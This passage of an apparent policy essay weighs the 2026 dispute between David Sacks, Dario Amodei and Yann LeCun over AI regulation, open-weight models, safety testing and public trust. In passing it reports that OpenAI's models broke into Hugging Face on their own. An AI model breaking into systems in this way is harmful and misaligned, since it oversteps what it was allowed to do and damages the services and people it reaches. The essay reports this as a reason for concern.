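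Kahn also noted that China already has stricter laws than America on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. So Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but labelling content does little to delay frontier models. The laws also don't disprove Sacks's prediction that China wouldn't adopt the *same* constraints.

Benedict Collins made a related objection in TechRadar, that the "obvious flaw" in "Pacing the Frontier" was that no other nation would have to obey. This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker one to Hassabis's plan, because a compulsory test for the American market would also bind foreign companies that want to sell there. Kahn had explained in July that such a test might even become a global standard, as American drug approvals have to some extent, but that it wouldn't stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own army.

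### Open models as the alternative

Sacks summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". In practice, distributing AI means releasing open-weight models, and Anthropic had fallen out with most of the industry over such models three weeks earlier.

In July, after reports that American officials might ban Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, although both depend on closed models. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

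Amodei explained why in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called the harmless ones a public good. Instead, he wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

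Sacks's phrase is therefore unfair to Amodei, who objects only to distributing models with dangerous abilities. But his three measures would probably leave the world with fewer strong open models. Chinese companies make most of the leading ones, and he wants to deny them chips and distillation. Open models could also be less likely to pass the tests. Amodei writes that developers can't easily put guardrails on an open model or withdraw it after release. A closed model with the same dangerous skills might pass because its owner can monitor users and refuse requests. That may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but the result could be close to a ban on the most capable open models.

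Yann LeCun made the broadest case for openness. TechFeed reports that he compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which made people more intelligent by giving them access to knowledge. He had already made the printing press comparison in June, when he defended people's access to Anthropic's best models after the American government cut foreigners off from them. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

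The comparison ignores what worries Amodei most. A printed book can explain how to break into a computer, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face themselves. LeCun also doubts the danger. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of a speech LeCun gave at a United Nations event and took him to be saying that fears of AI are being exaggerated, probably to bring about regulation that will destroy open-source rivals.

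LeCun's other argument is better. He thinks society needs AI systems with many different values for the same reason it needs many different newspapers. Amodei's reply to the case for open models was that whoever owns the most chips will still have the most power. That doesn't really answer LeCun, because a small newspaper can keep a large one honest even with far fewer readers.

A week after the exchange, Sacks praised an example that supports both sides. The legal technology startup Harvey had trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further on legal data to produce a specialised model called Tenet. Harvey didn't need a frontier lab's budget, which supports Sacks and LeCun. But it still depended on a company with a great many chips, as Amodei would expect, because Moonshot had to train Kimi K3 first.

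Jason Calacanis took Baker's story about the "only private company" as a warning to AI labs' customers. According to the notes to his other podcast, This Week In AI, he thinks a lab that expects to be the world's only company must be studying its customers' data and "planning to steal your business". His argument depends on a remark that Anthropic's staff denied, and the notes contain no evidence that Anthropic misuses anyone's data. But businesses have reason to worry even if the story is false. Anthropic sells its models to drug companies and by the autumn was searching for drugs itself, so a customer could well end up competing with its supplier. None of the four risks in Amodei's testing plan covers this kind of competition.

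### Regulation, distribution and public trust

The dispute over regulation also bears on whether people trust AI. People who distrust AI companies might feel better if someone independent could stop those companies, or if no small group controlled the technology. Neither side cited a poll that asked people to choose between the two, so the evidence is indirect.

In Anthropic's own survey, Americans were far more willing to leave decisions about AI to independent experts than to AI companies. That favours outside supervision by a body of such experts, though less so if AI companies pay for it. Nguyen and her colleagues compare industry funding of such a body to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated and lost the public's confidence in the 2008 financial crisis. They would bar industry money from the writing of safety standards and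 let the labs pay only for shared testing equipment.

A government regulator would have a different problem, since Morning Consult found that Americans trust the federal government with AI even less than they trust AI companies. In August the White House kept its new framework for testing models secret, which can't have helped, because people can't take much comfort from a safety test if they aren't allowed to know what it is. Hashim reports in *A secret AI framework won’t work* that a think tank and a group of Democratic senators were trying to get hold of the framework.

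There is less evidence that wide distribution would win trust. Sacks warned in January that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and he cited Stanford research on how optimism about AI varies around the world. But far more people welcome AI in China than in the United States, even though Kahn called China's AI laws stricter in some respects. This suggests that regulation needn't make people pessimistic, though it doesn't prove that regulation makes them optimistic, since China differs from America in many other ways. Most users probably don't know whether the model behind an app is open or closed, so making more models open might not change their feelings much.

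By September, Sacks had told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He may be right about the panic, but leaving safety to developers requires the public to rely on the companies' judgment, and the polls suggest that few Americans are ready to do that.

Both camps may also be offering the public something it didn't ask for. Nguyen and her colleagues doubt that people would trust a regulator that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examined jobs, privacy or inequality. Amodei made a similar point in his June essay, where he wrote that hostility to data centres is largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". This diagnosis differs somewhat from the crisis of trust he described two months later, and it calls for different remedies.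 The essay's suggestions include insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.
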